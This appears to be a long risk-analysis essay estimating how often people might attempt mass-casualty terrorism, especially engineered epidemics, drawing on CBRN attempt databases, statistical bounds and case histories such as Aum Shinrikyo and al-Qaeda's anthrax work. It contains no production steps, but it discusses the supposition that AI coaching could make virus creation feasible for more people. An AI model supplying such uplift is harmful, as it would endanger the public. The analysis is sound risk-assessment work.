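Extending their power law to 10,000 deaths gives a chance of roughly 6% over the same 40 years. That extrapolates far beyond the data, and the two alternative curves would give a lower chance. *Simple fusion-fission quantifies Israel-Palestine violence and suggests multi-adversary solution* (2024) cites a survey of individual conflicts in which the exponent ranged from 1.37 to 5.21. An attack ten times as deadly is 2.3 times as rare at the low end of that range and about 16,000 times as rare at the high end. A single worldwide curve averages over these differences.

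The curve also mostly describes attacks with guns and bombs. An engineered epidemic would spread by itself, so there is no reason to expect its death toll to follow the same curve. Clauset and Woodard note that chemical and biological attacks can be very large but have been so rare at every size that they add little to the historical estimate.

Their forecasts for 2012 to 2021 show how much the number of attacks matters, because they changed only that number and kept the distribution of attack sizes the same. With 400 deadly attacks a year, the forecast chance of at least one attack on the scale of 11 September was 4% to 12%. With 2,000 a year it was 19% to 46%, and with 10,000 it was 64% to 94%. No attack of that size occurred in those ten years, which is unsurprising on either of the two lower forecasts.

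### Attempts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

People who worry about terrorists killing 10,000 people are mostly thinking of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The University of Maryland keeps a separate database of attempts by non-state actors to obtain or use them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, cites a version of it with 581 attempts to obtain such a weapon, of which 263 succeeded. Individuals acting alone sought biological agents in 48 cases and obtained them in ten.

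Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes a newer version with 593 events from 1990 to 2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and the others did not reach that stage. War on the Rocks broke down an earlier set of 88 American events: 47 were attacks, six involved possession without use, and 35 were plots or failed attempts to acquire an agent.

More than three quarters of Binder's 593 events involved chemicals. Only 28 of the 284 attacks used a biological agent, and since 2011 every biological attack has used a toxin, a poison that does not spread from person to person. Binder could confirm deaths in 65 attacks, which killed 546 people in 35 years, about as many as terrorism of all kinds killed in five weeks of 2025. The true figure is probably higher, because nobody has published enough information to count the dead in 28 attacks.

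The events also cluster in time. Binder attributes the three main surges in attacks to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place during an insurgency. The number of events has tended to fall since about 2000, and no year after 2017 has had more than ten. An average over the whole period would overstate the rate in most years and understate it whenever an organisation takes up such weapons.

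W. Seth Carus's history of bioterrorism is an older count that covers only biological weapons. According to Righetti, Carus found 14 cases in the twentieth century of terrorists who took an interest in biological weapons, eight of whom acquired them. Fourteen cases would be alarming if only a thousand people had the means, but not if a hundred million did.

### A rate per able person: airline pilots

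Airline pilots are one of the few groups for which estimates of both numbers exist. A pilot flying a full airliner already has everything needed to kill everyone on board. Righetti counts six murder-suicides by commercial pilots between 1970 and 2024, using a list on Wikipedia and pointing to a 2016 study by Kenedi and others for details. He leaves out suspected cases. For the number of pilots he uses an estimate of 333,000 published in 2020 by CAE, a company that trains them. The calculation is then:

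333,000 pilots × 55 years ≈ 18.3 million pilot-years

6 ÷ 18.3 million ≈ 0.33 per million pilot-years

That is one murder-suicide for every three million years of pilots' working lives. With 333,000 pilots, it means one about every nine years.

This estimate is probably somewhat too low, because there were far fewer pilots in 1970 than in 2020. If the average number of pilots over the period was half the 2020 figure, the rate doubles to 0.66. Any suspected case that proved to be deliberate would raise it further. The sample is also small, and chance alone could produce six events if the true rate were anywhere between about 0.12 and 0.71. Even with these corrections, the rate is somewhere between about one in ten million and a few in a million, a narrower range than anyone can give with confidence for most kinds of mass killing.

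If the world had only 3,000 airline pilots, with the same inclinations as today's pilots, it could expect one deliberate crash in a thousand years, and people would reasonably say that pilots never do this. Deliberate crashes are a known problem in aviation because hundreds of thousands of people can cause one.

The rate for pilots does not apply directly to epidemics. A pilot can act on an impulse that lasts a few minutes, while someone making a biological weapon would have to remain intent on killing for months. A crash also kills at most a few hundred people, far below the threshold for a catastrophe. Righetti thinks people able to start an epidemic are less than a tenth as likely to try as pilots are to commit murder-suicide.

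### How many people would try to start an epidemic?

Righetti needed to estimate how often lone actors try to cause an epidemic with a virus they have made. He counted only people who would spend at least a month of serious effort on it in a given year. There are too few clear cases to measure this directly, so he looked for comparable behaviour.

In the Maryland database, Righetti found 13 instances over about 30 years of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins. He assumed that half of those involved had a university education, then divided by the number of years and by the roughly 21 million people with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, which gives 0.01 attempts per million person-years. Some of those people would not have wanted an epidemic, and others who did want one may be missing from the database. Righetti guesses that these two errors roughly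 cancel.

Righetti's other main comparison is with violence in general. His main text puts that rate at about 0.1 per million person-years, ten times the CBRN figure, based on 32 plots to assassinate American presidents per 400 million person-years. This looks like a slip, because his appendix starts from the same 32 plots since the Second World War and an average of 175 million American adults. Over nearly 80 years, that makes about 14 billion person-years, or roughly one plot per 400 million, as the appendix correctly gives. The rate is then 0.0025 per million, which is below the CBRN figure.

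The appendix has several other comparisons, which look like this when converted to the same unit:

| Behaviour | Rate per million person-years |
|---|---|
| Murder-suicide by airline pilots | 0.33 |
| Serial killing, United States | 0.05 to 0.33 |
| Mass shootings, United States | 0.08 |
| Public mass shootings only | 0.015 |
| Pursuit of biological agents other than toxins | 0.01 |
| Plots to kill an American president | 0.0025 |
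| CBRN plotters who might have chosen a pandemic agent | 0.002 |

The last row comes from case studies by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who judged which groups and individuals would have pursued a pandemic agent if it had been biologically feasible. She estimated about 2.5 cases between 1970 and 2024.

Righetti thinks attempts to start an epidemic are more than ten times rarer than mass shootings, which would put them below 0.008. With the presidential figure corrected, most of his evidence from past behaviour therefore points to 0.01 or less.

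Righetti also estimated the rate of attempts from how common certain beliefs are. He estimated that about 0.2% of American adults hold views, such as hatred of humanity or a wish for the apocalypse, that in an extreme form could justify starting an epidemic. He then multiplied this by the share of people in other movements who turn to violence. His middle estimate was one attempt per 2.1 billion person-years, or about 0.0005 per million person-years. He thinks this method is more likely to underestimate the rate than overestimate it, partly because it leaves out people with no ideology.

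In a survey, 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave far higher estimates. Their answers implied about 10 serious attempts a year per million trained biologists. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people have doctorates in laboratory biology, which would mean one or two serious attempts by them every year. He suspects that some respondents misunderstood the question, and treats the survey as an upper limit.

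He settled on 0.3 per million a year for people with those doctorates, 0.03 for science and engineering graduates, and 0.01 for everyone else. He gives biologists a higher rate because they are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed, which may make them more willing to try. His ranges for the biologists and the graduates run from a tenth of each figure to ten times as much. The appendix's overall estimate, for an average person, is 0.001. Much of the gap between these numbers comes from judgement. If a million people were able to start an epidemic, a rate of 0.3 would mean an attempt about every three years, while a rate of 0.001 would mean one every thousand years.

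### What no attempts can rule out

The absence of attempts among a few experts is weak evidence about millions of people, but it puts an upper limit on the attempt rate. Suppose 20,000 people have been able to start an epidemic for the past 30 years, and none has tried. Righetti's estimate for laboratory biologists with doctorates is similar, at 22,000.

If each person makes attempts at a rate *r*, and the group has lived through *X* person-years, the chance of seeing no attempts is exp(−*rX*). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none is the one that makes this chance 5%:

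exp(−*rX*) = 0.05, so *rX* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*X*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/*X* is the 95% upper bound on the rate. Here *X* is 600,000 person-years (20,000 people × 30 years), so the bound is 5 attempts per million people per year. This upper bound is 15 times the rate at which airline pilots deliberately crash their planes.

The table compares four possible rates of attempts. The middle column gives the chance that 20,000 people with the means would make no attempts in 30 years, and the right-hand column shows what the same rate would mean if a million people had the means.

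| Attempts per million person-years | Chance of none in 30 years | With a million able people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.4% | One a century |
| 0.33 (the pilot rate) | 82% | One every three years |
| 1 | 55% | One a year |
| 5 | 5% | Five a year |

We should therefore expect thirty years without an attempt whether biologists almost never want to cause an epidemic or are as inclined to mass murder as airline pilots. To rule out the pilot rate at the same 95% level, researchers would need about 9 million person-years without an attempt. That would take 450 years with a group of 20,000 people, or nine years with a million.

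The figure of 5 per million is only an upper bound. The absence of attempts is consistent with any lower rate, and comparisons with other kinds of violence suggest that the true rate is hundreds of times lower. The bound also depends on the size of the group, and would rise to 50 per million if only 2,000 people really had everything they needed.

### Attempts nobody hears about

The rule of three assumes that any attempt would have become known. If only a fraction *d* of attempts become known, the upper bound rises to 3/(*dX*). If one attempt in 30 becomes known, the bound for the 20,000 biologists is 150 per million instead of 5.

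Righetti found about eight public incidents involving ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If they are right, there are at least 30 such people for every public incident, but their evidence isn't public, so outsiders can't check it.

A second database from Binder's team provides a partial check. It covers CBRN crimes without an ideological motive, mostly from 2014 to 2023. Of its 71 events, 62% were in the United States and about 20 involved ricin. That is roughly two ricin cases a year worldwide, several times Righetti's public figure for the United States but still well short of ten a year. The team used only open sources, so part of the gap reflects how hard people look and what they include. For example, four of the five toxin attacks on American presidents since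 2012 are missing from the terrorism database because they were plainly criminal. People can also use ricin against a single victim, so these figures are better evidence of how many cases stay hidden than of how many people want mass death.

Countries also differ in how much they make public. In the terrorism database, the Chinese government reported 22 events for 1998, all by one group, and only two for all the other years from 1990 to 2024 combined. Binder thinks the United States dominates the data on individuals largely because its courts are unusually open. Even there, according to Righetti, police have no general duty to report ideological crimes that they stop at the state or local level.

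Statistics that count only attacks often leave out known plots. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) lists 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots, so a count of attacks would miss nearly half of the known cases. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that between 2022 and 2025 the authorities foiled 68% of terrorist plots involving only adults and 97% of those involving a minor. A person who reads about a weapon for a month and then loses interest usually won't appear in any database. Pilots are the exception, because a crashed airliner is impossible to hide.

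Finding more hidden attempts would not by itself mean that today's risk is higher. If 30 times as many people try to use ricin as the public cases suggest, and no deaths have been missed, then each attempt must be 30 times less likely to kill than those cases suggest. In the formula for total risk, *r* goes up, *s* goes down and their product stays the same. But the hidden attempts would matter if AI makes success more likely, because people who have already tried and failed have shown intent and may need only help to succeed.

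## Why do most terrorists not attempt mass killing?

Terrorists may hold back from mass killing because they do not want it or because they think it is too hard. If they do not want it, giving more people the means should change little, but if the difficulty deters them, an easier method could lead to attempts by people who have never appeared in any database.

### Attackers who need an audience

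The RAND analyst Brian Jenkins gave the best-known explanation in *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (1975). He argued that the fear and publicity around anything nuclear might attract terrorists, but that most had no interest in widespread destruction. They "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead", he concluded. According to Miller's *Catastrophe Update*, this became a widely accepted maxim, but Bruce Hoffman, a former RAND colleague of Jenkins, challenged it almost 20 years later. In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* (1976), Jenkins added that mass casualties could alienate the population. He thought hoaxes and minor incidents were more likely than a bomb.

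Terrorists who want concessions have a further reason for restraint. In *Do the Means Match the Ends?*, Talibova and Wayne (2017) expect groups with limited aims to inflict persistent pain until a government gives way. This works only if the group can stop once the government concedes, and a group that can call off a bombing campaign can't call off an epidemic.

By 2006 Jenkins had changed his mind about many terrorists, writing in *The New Age of Terrorism* that they now wanted "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead". Earlier groups had held back partly for moral reasons and partly to stay united, keep their supporters and avoid a crackdown. Then, in long and brutal conflicts, the squeamish dropped out. Terrorism became so common that it took more deaths to make headlines, and ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism replaced political aims. The deadliest attacks killed tens of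 people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s and thousands in 2001.

That rise is weaker evidence of a change in motives than it looks. Attack sizes are heavy-tailed, so the record death toll tends to rise as attacks accumulate, even if motives stay the same. The record has also stopped rising, since no terrorist attack in the 25 years after 11 September 2001 has killed as many people.

Jenkins still thought that some terrorists operated below their capacity. Even the most fanatical jihadists argued about whether beheadings were counterproductive and how many Muslim bystanders they could accept killing. Some groups had owned accurate surface-to-air missiles for years, he wrote, without using them against airliners outside conflict zones. He overlooked at least one case, when attackers in Mombasa fired two missiles at an Israeli airliner in November 2002 and missed. But such attacks have been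 rare enough to suggest that lack of access to missiles was not the only thing holding these groups back.

### Why guns and bombs are usually enough

*Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal* covers 5,000 attacks, of which 79% involved firearms and 39% explosives (some involved both). A group with many kinds of weapons has to keep people skilled in each, so it can make sense to stick to a few that work against many targets.

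In *Choose Your Weapon*, Koehler-Derrick and Milton (2017) used data on more than 350 groups to explain why some rely more on guns and others on bombs. They argue that the choice depends on a group's goals and size. Gunmen run a higher risk than bombers, so a group with few recruits can't depend on guns, but a group that wants to keep order in a territory needs them. The theory did not fit militias or the groups with the most expansive goals, which extend across national borders.

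Lone actors also tend to attempt what they can manage. In *An army of one*, Ackerman and Pinson (2014) concluded that lone actors largely fit their CBRN ambitions to their capabilities, and found that their plots and attacks had been cruder, smaller and less frequent than those of formal organisations. START, the University of Maryland's terrorism centre, summarised the same research in *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, which covers 458 events between 1990 and 2011. Lone actors, including small independent cells, made up 14% of the perpetrators. Their events ended in an attack 51% of the time, compared with 42% for formal organisations, perhaps because lone actors attempted easier things.

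These explanations are not very reassuring about AI. If a group uses bombs because they are cheap and familiar, it may switch to a deadlier weapon when one becomes cheap and familiar too. And if lone actors fit their ambitions to their capabilities, they may become more ambitious as they become more capable.

### Comrades and leaders

Terrorism rarely achieves its political aims. *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Abrahms, 2006) studied the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. Together, they achieved 7% of their 42 policy objectives. Groups that attacked civilians more often than military targets consistently failed, whatever their demands. The list leaves out groups that had won and disbanded before 2001, but the success rate was also low in a larger count, in which only 4% of 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006 obtained their strategic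 demands.

Terrorists go on killing civilians in small numbers even though it doesn't work, so they probably don't avoid mass killing just because it wouldn't work. Either they misjudge what works or they care about something else, and both possibilities cast some doubt on Jenkins's early picture of terrorists as calculating.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, thinks terrorists care about belonging and status. He relies on Abrahms's list of puzzles about how terrorist groups behave. They often attack anonymously, which leaves governments unable to offer them anything. They fight rivals who have the same political programme, and they resist disbanding even after their original grievance is gone. Gwern adds that they neglect cheap ways of doing great damage. Al-Qaeda's 2010 attempt to bomb cargo aircraft cost $4,200, according to its magazine, yet there have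 been few operations like it.

A person who joins a terrorist group for comradeship has little reason to want a weapon that takes months of laboratory work and might kill their comrades. Gwern's point about neglected attacks is less convincing, because the authorities foil a large share of plots and the public never hears of some of them. Most of his evidence also comes from members of organisations, so it may not apply to lone actors, who have no comrades to impress or protect.

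Leaders can also restrain their followers. In a guest post for the website Political Violence at a Glance, Abrahms reported that militant groups became more likely to attack civilians after drone strikes had weakened their leadership. Decentralised groups and operatives far from their leaders were also more likely to attack civilians. A lone actor has no leader to restrain them in this way.

### Weapons that reach the attacker's own side

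*Going Viral* (Ackerman et al., 2022), from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, argues that a contagious disease can infect an attacker's friends as well as his enemies. A group that uses a contagious weapon has to accept that it may kill some of its own supporters and that the survivors may turn against the group. A state that gave terrorists such a weapon could end up with the epidemic at home.

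Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State have so far acted as this argument predicts. Righetti notes that both directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread between people, such as chemicals and anthrax, rather than something like Ebola. Those weapons may also have seemed easier to make, so the choice does not prove that the groups were avoiding contagion. An epidemic would spread beyond a group's enemies, but a wish to spare fellow believers does not rule out killing others on a large scale by other means. In 2003, according to the Combating Terrorism Center, a Saudi cleric issued a fatwa approving the use of weapons of mass destruction against large numbers of American civilians.

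This restraint matters because contagion would allow a small team to kill 10,000 people without making and spreading a huge quantity of anything. The restraint depends on the attacker having a side to protect.

### People who might welcome human extinction

In *Who would destroy the world?*, an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Torres (2016) asked, "If the means were available, who exactly would destroy the world?" and complained that existential risk researchers had hardly discussed the question.

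At least one group has had something close to this aim. RISE, a green anarchist group in Chicago in the 1970s, sought biological weapons to kill most of humanity so that enlightened environmentalists could repopulate the Earth. For RISE, the indiscriminate spread of a disease was an attraction. Ackerman and his co-authors expect that it would also attract apocalyptic cults, some environmental extremists, and far-right "accelerationists", who want to hasten the collapse of society. They add that few groups have apocalyptic ideologies, and even fewer of these have meaningful capabilities.

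Righetti's list of worrying ideologies includes doomsday cults, eco-terrorism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into the world. Few anti-natalists want to hurt anyone, but one bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025, killing only himself. Righetti also cites later work by Torres on online communities whose members discuss using pathogens and accept that bystanders would die. Righetti suggests that lone actors may be more willing to kill indiscriminately because they have fewer allies.

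Many lone actors have private grievances or delusions instead of an ideology, and they usually choose smaller targets. Such motives appear in about 17% of the bioterrorism incidents that Ackerman and his co-authors draw on. In a study of 51 chemical and biological cases with these motives, the perpetrators were most likely to attack individuals, and 27 cases involved contaminated food or other products.

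Nobody has measured how many people want humanity to end. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, who on the whole saw preventing extinction as a priority for society. But a sample of this size reveals little about very rare wishes. Even if no participant had welcomed extinction, the rule of three would show only that fewer than about one person in 700 does, which could still be up to 1.4 million people in a population of a billion. Righetti's figure of 0.2% of American adults with potentially dangerous views would amount to about four people in the sample.

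### Few who want to, or few who think they can

*Going Viral* counts 38 attacks involving biological weapons among the more than 200,000 attacks in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2019. Manheim infers from the rarity of terrorism that most people do not want to commit it. Ackerman and his co-authors also put much weight on ideology, but they write that the lack of any successful mass-casualty attack with a contagious agent, and the occurrence of only 11 small incidents since 2012, "demonstrate the difficulty" of acquiring all but the crudest weapons.

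We can't tell which reading is right from the number of attempts. Suppose ten people in one country want to start an epidemic and all ten believe they could, while in another country 1,000 people want to but only ten believe they could. Police in both countries would see the same number of plots, because each country has ten people who might try. If an AI model then persuaded half of the doubters that they could do it, the second country would have 505 potential attackers, while the first would still have ten because it had no doubters.

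The usual way of describing the problem makes this hard to see. It defines intent to include being ready to begin work, so a man who would love to cause an epidemic but thinks he has no chance of succeeding has no intent. If he came to believe he could succeed, he would gain intent without becoming any more hostile to humanity.

It would help to know what people who wanted mass death did instead when they judged it too hard. The Palm Springs bomber opposed human reproduction but attacked one clinic. He may have wanted only to attack the clinic, or that may have been the largest attack he thought he could carry out.

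### Whether intent rises when a method gets easier

People give up on long projects, and this alone would make harder attacks rarer. Righetti estimates that each time the length of an attack project doubles, about half of the would-be attackers drop out. Of those willing to spend a month making a biological weapon, about 32% would keep going for three months and 8% for a year. If AI cut a year's work to three months, four times as many people would finish it. The estimate is uncertain (his range for a year is 2% to 30%), but it would be strange if the time required made no difference.

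The chance of success should matter too. Righetti thinks a person is less likely to start a year-long project with a 1% chance of working than a three-month project with a 20% chance. So he allows for some increase in intent when he models a future AI that coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning. Among science and engineering graduates, the share able to make a virus rises from about 1% to 11%, and he assumes that the attempt rate among those who are able doubles, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million a year. He leaves the attempt rate unchanged for biologists with doctorates.

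A method that works for one group can also spread to others, even those that had avoided it. Jenkins describes how terrorists learn from one another, write manuals and copy successful tactics. For instance, they had long avoided kidnapping for ransom because it made them look like common criminals, but once some groups were earning tens of millions of dollars from it, others took it up.

Attacks also come in waves. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and that half were carried out by people inspired by a group they had no connection to. He also points to studies suggesting that media coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to more of them. But a war or a recruitment campaign can also move many people to attack at once, so a wave doesn't prove imitation. Someone can copy a shooting within days, but copying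 a biological attack would take months, and the urge may pass in that time.

If imitation does happen, it gives the size of the able group extra importance. Suppose each attempt inspires *m* further attempts on average, and each of those inspires *m* more. As long as *m* is below 1, every original attempt leads to a total of

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

attempts. The more able people hear about an attack, the more potential imitators there are, so *m* should grow with the able group. To take invented figures, let *m* be 0.005 when 1,000 people are able to act, and 0.5 when 100,000 are. The able group has grown 100-fold, and so has the number of original attempts. But each original attempt now leads to two attempts in total instead of barely more than one, so the overall number has grown about 200-fold. With 200,000 able people *m* would reach 1, and attempts would go on inspiring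 others until something changed.

COVID-19 tested part of this idea by showing everyone how much harm a virus could do. Some experts worried that terrorists would take notice. Ali Soufan, a former FBI agent, warned in CTC Sentinel (2020) that the barriers to biological weapons remained high but were gradually falling. Yet researchers who studied how the Islamic State and al-Qaeda talked about the pandemic found no sign that it had made either group more interested in such weapons. RAND's *Implications of the Pandemic for Terrorist Interest in Biological Weapons* (2022) judges that both groups are unlikely to pursue them, because doing so is difficult and easier alternatives exist.

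Ackerman and his co-authors reached a similar view by using expert judgement, rather than counts of plots, to rate each type of terrorist on a five-step scale from very low to very high. They thought the pandemic had probably reduced most Islamist extremists' interest in contagious weapons. They raised their ratings only for apocalyptic groups, environmental extremists and parts of the extreme right, and by no more than one step.

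The pandemic is good evidence that publicity about a disease does not by itself make organised jihadists want to cause an outbreak, but weaker evidence about how they would respond to a successful attack. COVID-19 showed that a virus could kill millions of people, but not that a terrorist could make one. An epidemic would also kill followers of the two groups RAND studied, and those groups would be unlikely to reveal a secret programme.

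### What restraint means for the motive argument

The argument that terrorists lack the motive for mass killing is strongest for organisations. Most have supporters they could lose and leaders who can forbid mass killing, and guns and bombs already serve their purposes. AI would not remove these reasons for restraint. Lone actors have fewer such reasons, and what they attempt seems to depend more on what they think they can do.

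This affects how far anyone can rely on past attempt rates. Righetti's figure of 0.01 attempts per million person-years covers all science and engineering graduates. Most of them had no reason to believe they could make a biological weapon, so the figure reflects doubt about succeeding as well as unwillingness to kill. The rate of murder-suicide among airline pilots, who know they can kill everyone on board, is about 33 times higher. Much of that gap may exist because crashing an aircraft takes far less persistence. But part of it may exist because some people would have tried to cause an epidemic if they had thought they could. The motive argument is sound only if there are very few such people.

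## What happened to those who tried to use weapons of mass destruction?

Very few people have wanted a weapon of mass destruction enough to start making one, but some of those who did had money, trained scientists and years to work. Some failed because the work was too difficult, some chose to hold back, and police stopped others.

| Case | Resources and skill | Aim | Deaths from the weapon | Main limit |
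|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshees, 1984 | A commune of thousands with its own medical staff | Keep voters at home | 0 | Choice |
| Aum Shinrikyo, biological, 1990–93 | Great wealth, a doctor and a virologist | Mass death | 0 | Hands-on skill, organisation |
| Aum Shinrikyo, sarin, 1993–95 | Great wealth, trained chemists | Mass death | 22 | Police pressure, poor delivery |
| Al-Qaeda, to 2001 | A safe haven and a few scientists | Mass death | 0 | Skill and materials, then war |
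| Anthrax letters, 2001 | An army laboratory, if the FBI is right | Disputed | 5 | Probably choice |
| Islamic State, 2014–17 | A captured city and former state weapons engineers | Battlefield advantage and terror | Unknown, probably low | Skill, then war |
| Hyderabad ricin plot, 2025 | One doctor with foreign handlers | Mass poisoning, according to prosecutors | 0 | Detection |

### Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons

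Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that his followers could avert the apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* suggests that the last change followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won almost no votes.

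Hardly any terrorists have had such resources. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) put the cult's membership at 40,000 to 60,000 worldwide and its assets at more than $1 billion. It also found that the cult recruited scientists in Japan, Russia and elsewhere to develop weapons of mass destruction. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

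Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study that draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the project. Some of the interviewees were on death row. Bleek, who worked on the project's early stages, writes that nobody seems to have questioned the interviewees in detail about biological weapons before, because the Japanese authorities cared more about the chemical weapons that had killed people.

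In 1990 the cult made huge quantities of what its members believed was botulinum toxin, an extremely potent poison. They released it near Narita airport, the parliament, two American naval bases and other sites. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. One member fell into a vat of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms of poisoning. In 1992 the cult turned to anthrax, and its releases the following year may have killed some birds and pets but apparently harmed no people. A second attempt with botulinum toxin in 1993 also failed.

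Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the cult never obtained an organism capable of doing harm. Even if it had, he thinks other obstacles would have stopped it. The cult would have struggled to grow the organism, its members would almost certainly have infected themselves, and its crude way of spreading it would have made few other people ill, if any. Asahara concluded from the failures that Americans exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

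Danzig blamed much of Aum's failure with biological weapons on a lack of practical skill. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), whereas someone with the right training can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe. The cult's lead biologist was a virologist working with bacteria, so Aum is a poor test of what an expert in the right field could have done.

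The way the cult organised its weapons programme added to its difficulties. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reproduces the main observations of Danzig's team, who found that the leaders did most of the important work themselves. This kept the programme secret but cut it off from people with useful skills. The leaders also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. More money would not have solved either problem.

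Aum had the motive to cause mass death. Its leaders went from strangling a follower who wanted to leave to trying to poison a city, and Danzig's team found no sign that anyone resisted the change of weapons. The leaders persuaded, isolated or killed members who objected to violence, and they continued despite accidents and repeated failures. Aum's biological programme is therefore the clearest case of people who wanted mass death, tried for years to cause it, and failed because they lacked the ability.

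### Aum's turn to sarin

The cult was much more successful with chemical weapons. In June 1994 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. In March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 and injuring more than 5,800, according to *Other Violent Incidents* by Japan's Ministry of Justice. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* reports that a fourteenth victim of the subway attack died in 2020, which brings the death toll of the two attacks to 22.

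Asahara had wanted far more deaths. By December 1994 the cult had finished, or almost finished, a plant for making sarin in bulk. According to WWRN's *Breakdown of district court ruling on Aum guru Asahara*, the court that convicted him ruled that he planned to spray a massive amount of sarin in Tokyo, destroy the capital and bring the country under Aum's rule. Senator Sam Nunn spoke of plans to kill "literally tens of thousands of people" in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Vulnerable to Cult Attacks, Sen. Nunn Says*. Even if the goal was only 10,000 deaths, the two attacks caused about 0.2% of that number.

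That comparison understates the cult's capability, because the subway attack was not the one it had been preparing. According to the court, Asahara and his aides plotted the subway attack in a limousine two days beforehand, hoping to thwart police raids. The cult used a crude method to release the sarin. Transformer estimates that it could have killed hundreds of people, and potentially thousands, had it carried out its original plan. Danzig's team also judged the chemical programme more capable than the subway attack suggested.

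The police greatly hindered Aum, often without knowing it. In 1990 they arrested three of its leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The cult expected a raid to follow and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police did not know existed. But they also missed good opportunities. In 1993 the police took samples after neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the anthrax releases, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Danzig's team called the police pursuit "remarkably lax" but found that even occasional enforcement had badly disrupted Aum's weapons work.

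Aum's biological weapons didn't work, and more time might not have helped. But its chemists could already make sarin, and they might have made much more of it if they had been left undisturbed for a few more months.

### Al-Qaeda and Islamic State

Al-Qaeda was still trying to make biological weapons when it carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its recruits in Afghanistan included Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, and Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain who had studied in the United States. They had a laboratory and were working on anthrax when the American invasion in late 2001 ended the project. Accounts differ on whether they ever had a dangerous strain. Malaysia later jailed Sufaat and released him in November 2008, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Al-Qaeda had lost its laboratory, but Sufaat, who had run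 the anthrax work, still had whatever skill he had acquired.

Al-Qaeda also wanted nuclear weapons and sought help from retired Pakistani nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former UN weapons inspector, reviewed the evidence in 2002 and concluded it was virtually impossible for the group to have acquired a nuclear weapon of any type. American government analysts agreed, according to another article from the Combating Terrorism Center. Contact with the scientists did not give al-Qaeda the material to make a bomb.

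Mowatt-Larssen, in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, takes the group's efforts more seriously. He led the American government's work after 11 September to find out what weapons al-Qaeda had. He thinks its leaders were prepared to wait years for something that could kill on a large scale, and deliberately passed over smaller attacks. If they had wanted to carry out small attacks, he writes in a passage quoted by the Deccan Herald, "there is little doubt they could have done so now". He may be right, but the lack of small attacks could also mean that the group had no working weapon.

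Islamic State had advantages al-Qaeda never had. It captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014, including the university's laboratories, and it recruited veterans of Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons programme. It repeatedly used chlorine and home-made mustard agent in Iraq and Syria. Investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons held it responsible for a mustard attack on the Syrian town of Marea in 2015.

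Islamic State's chemical weapons killed far fewer people than its guns and bombs. Binder's database records 546 confirmed deaths from CBRN attacks by all groups worldwide, and nothing suggests that Islamic State came close to causing a catastrophe with chemicals. Its chemical weapons were crude, and it was making them during a war in which American forces killed one of its weapons engineers in January 2015 and captured the head of its chemical unit the following year. It also had less reason than a small cell to depend on such weapons, because it already had an army.

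### Attackers who did not seek mass death

In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella. They made 751 people ill, 45 of whom went to hospital, but nobody died. The attack was a trial run for a plan by the commune's leaders to win a county election by making other voters too ill to vote. Aum, despite its wealth, never managed to make anyone ill with a biological agent, but it was attempting something much harder.

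Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. They learned the contamination was deliberate only a year later, when Rajneesh fell out with his senior aides and publicly accused them. If the leaders had stayed on good terms, the largest bioterrorist attack in American history might have been recorded as the result of poor hygiene.

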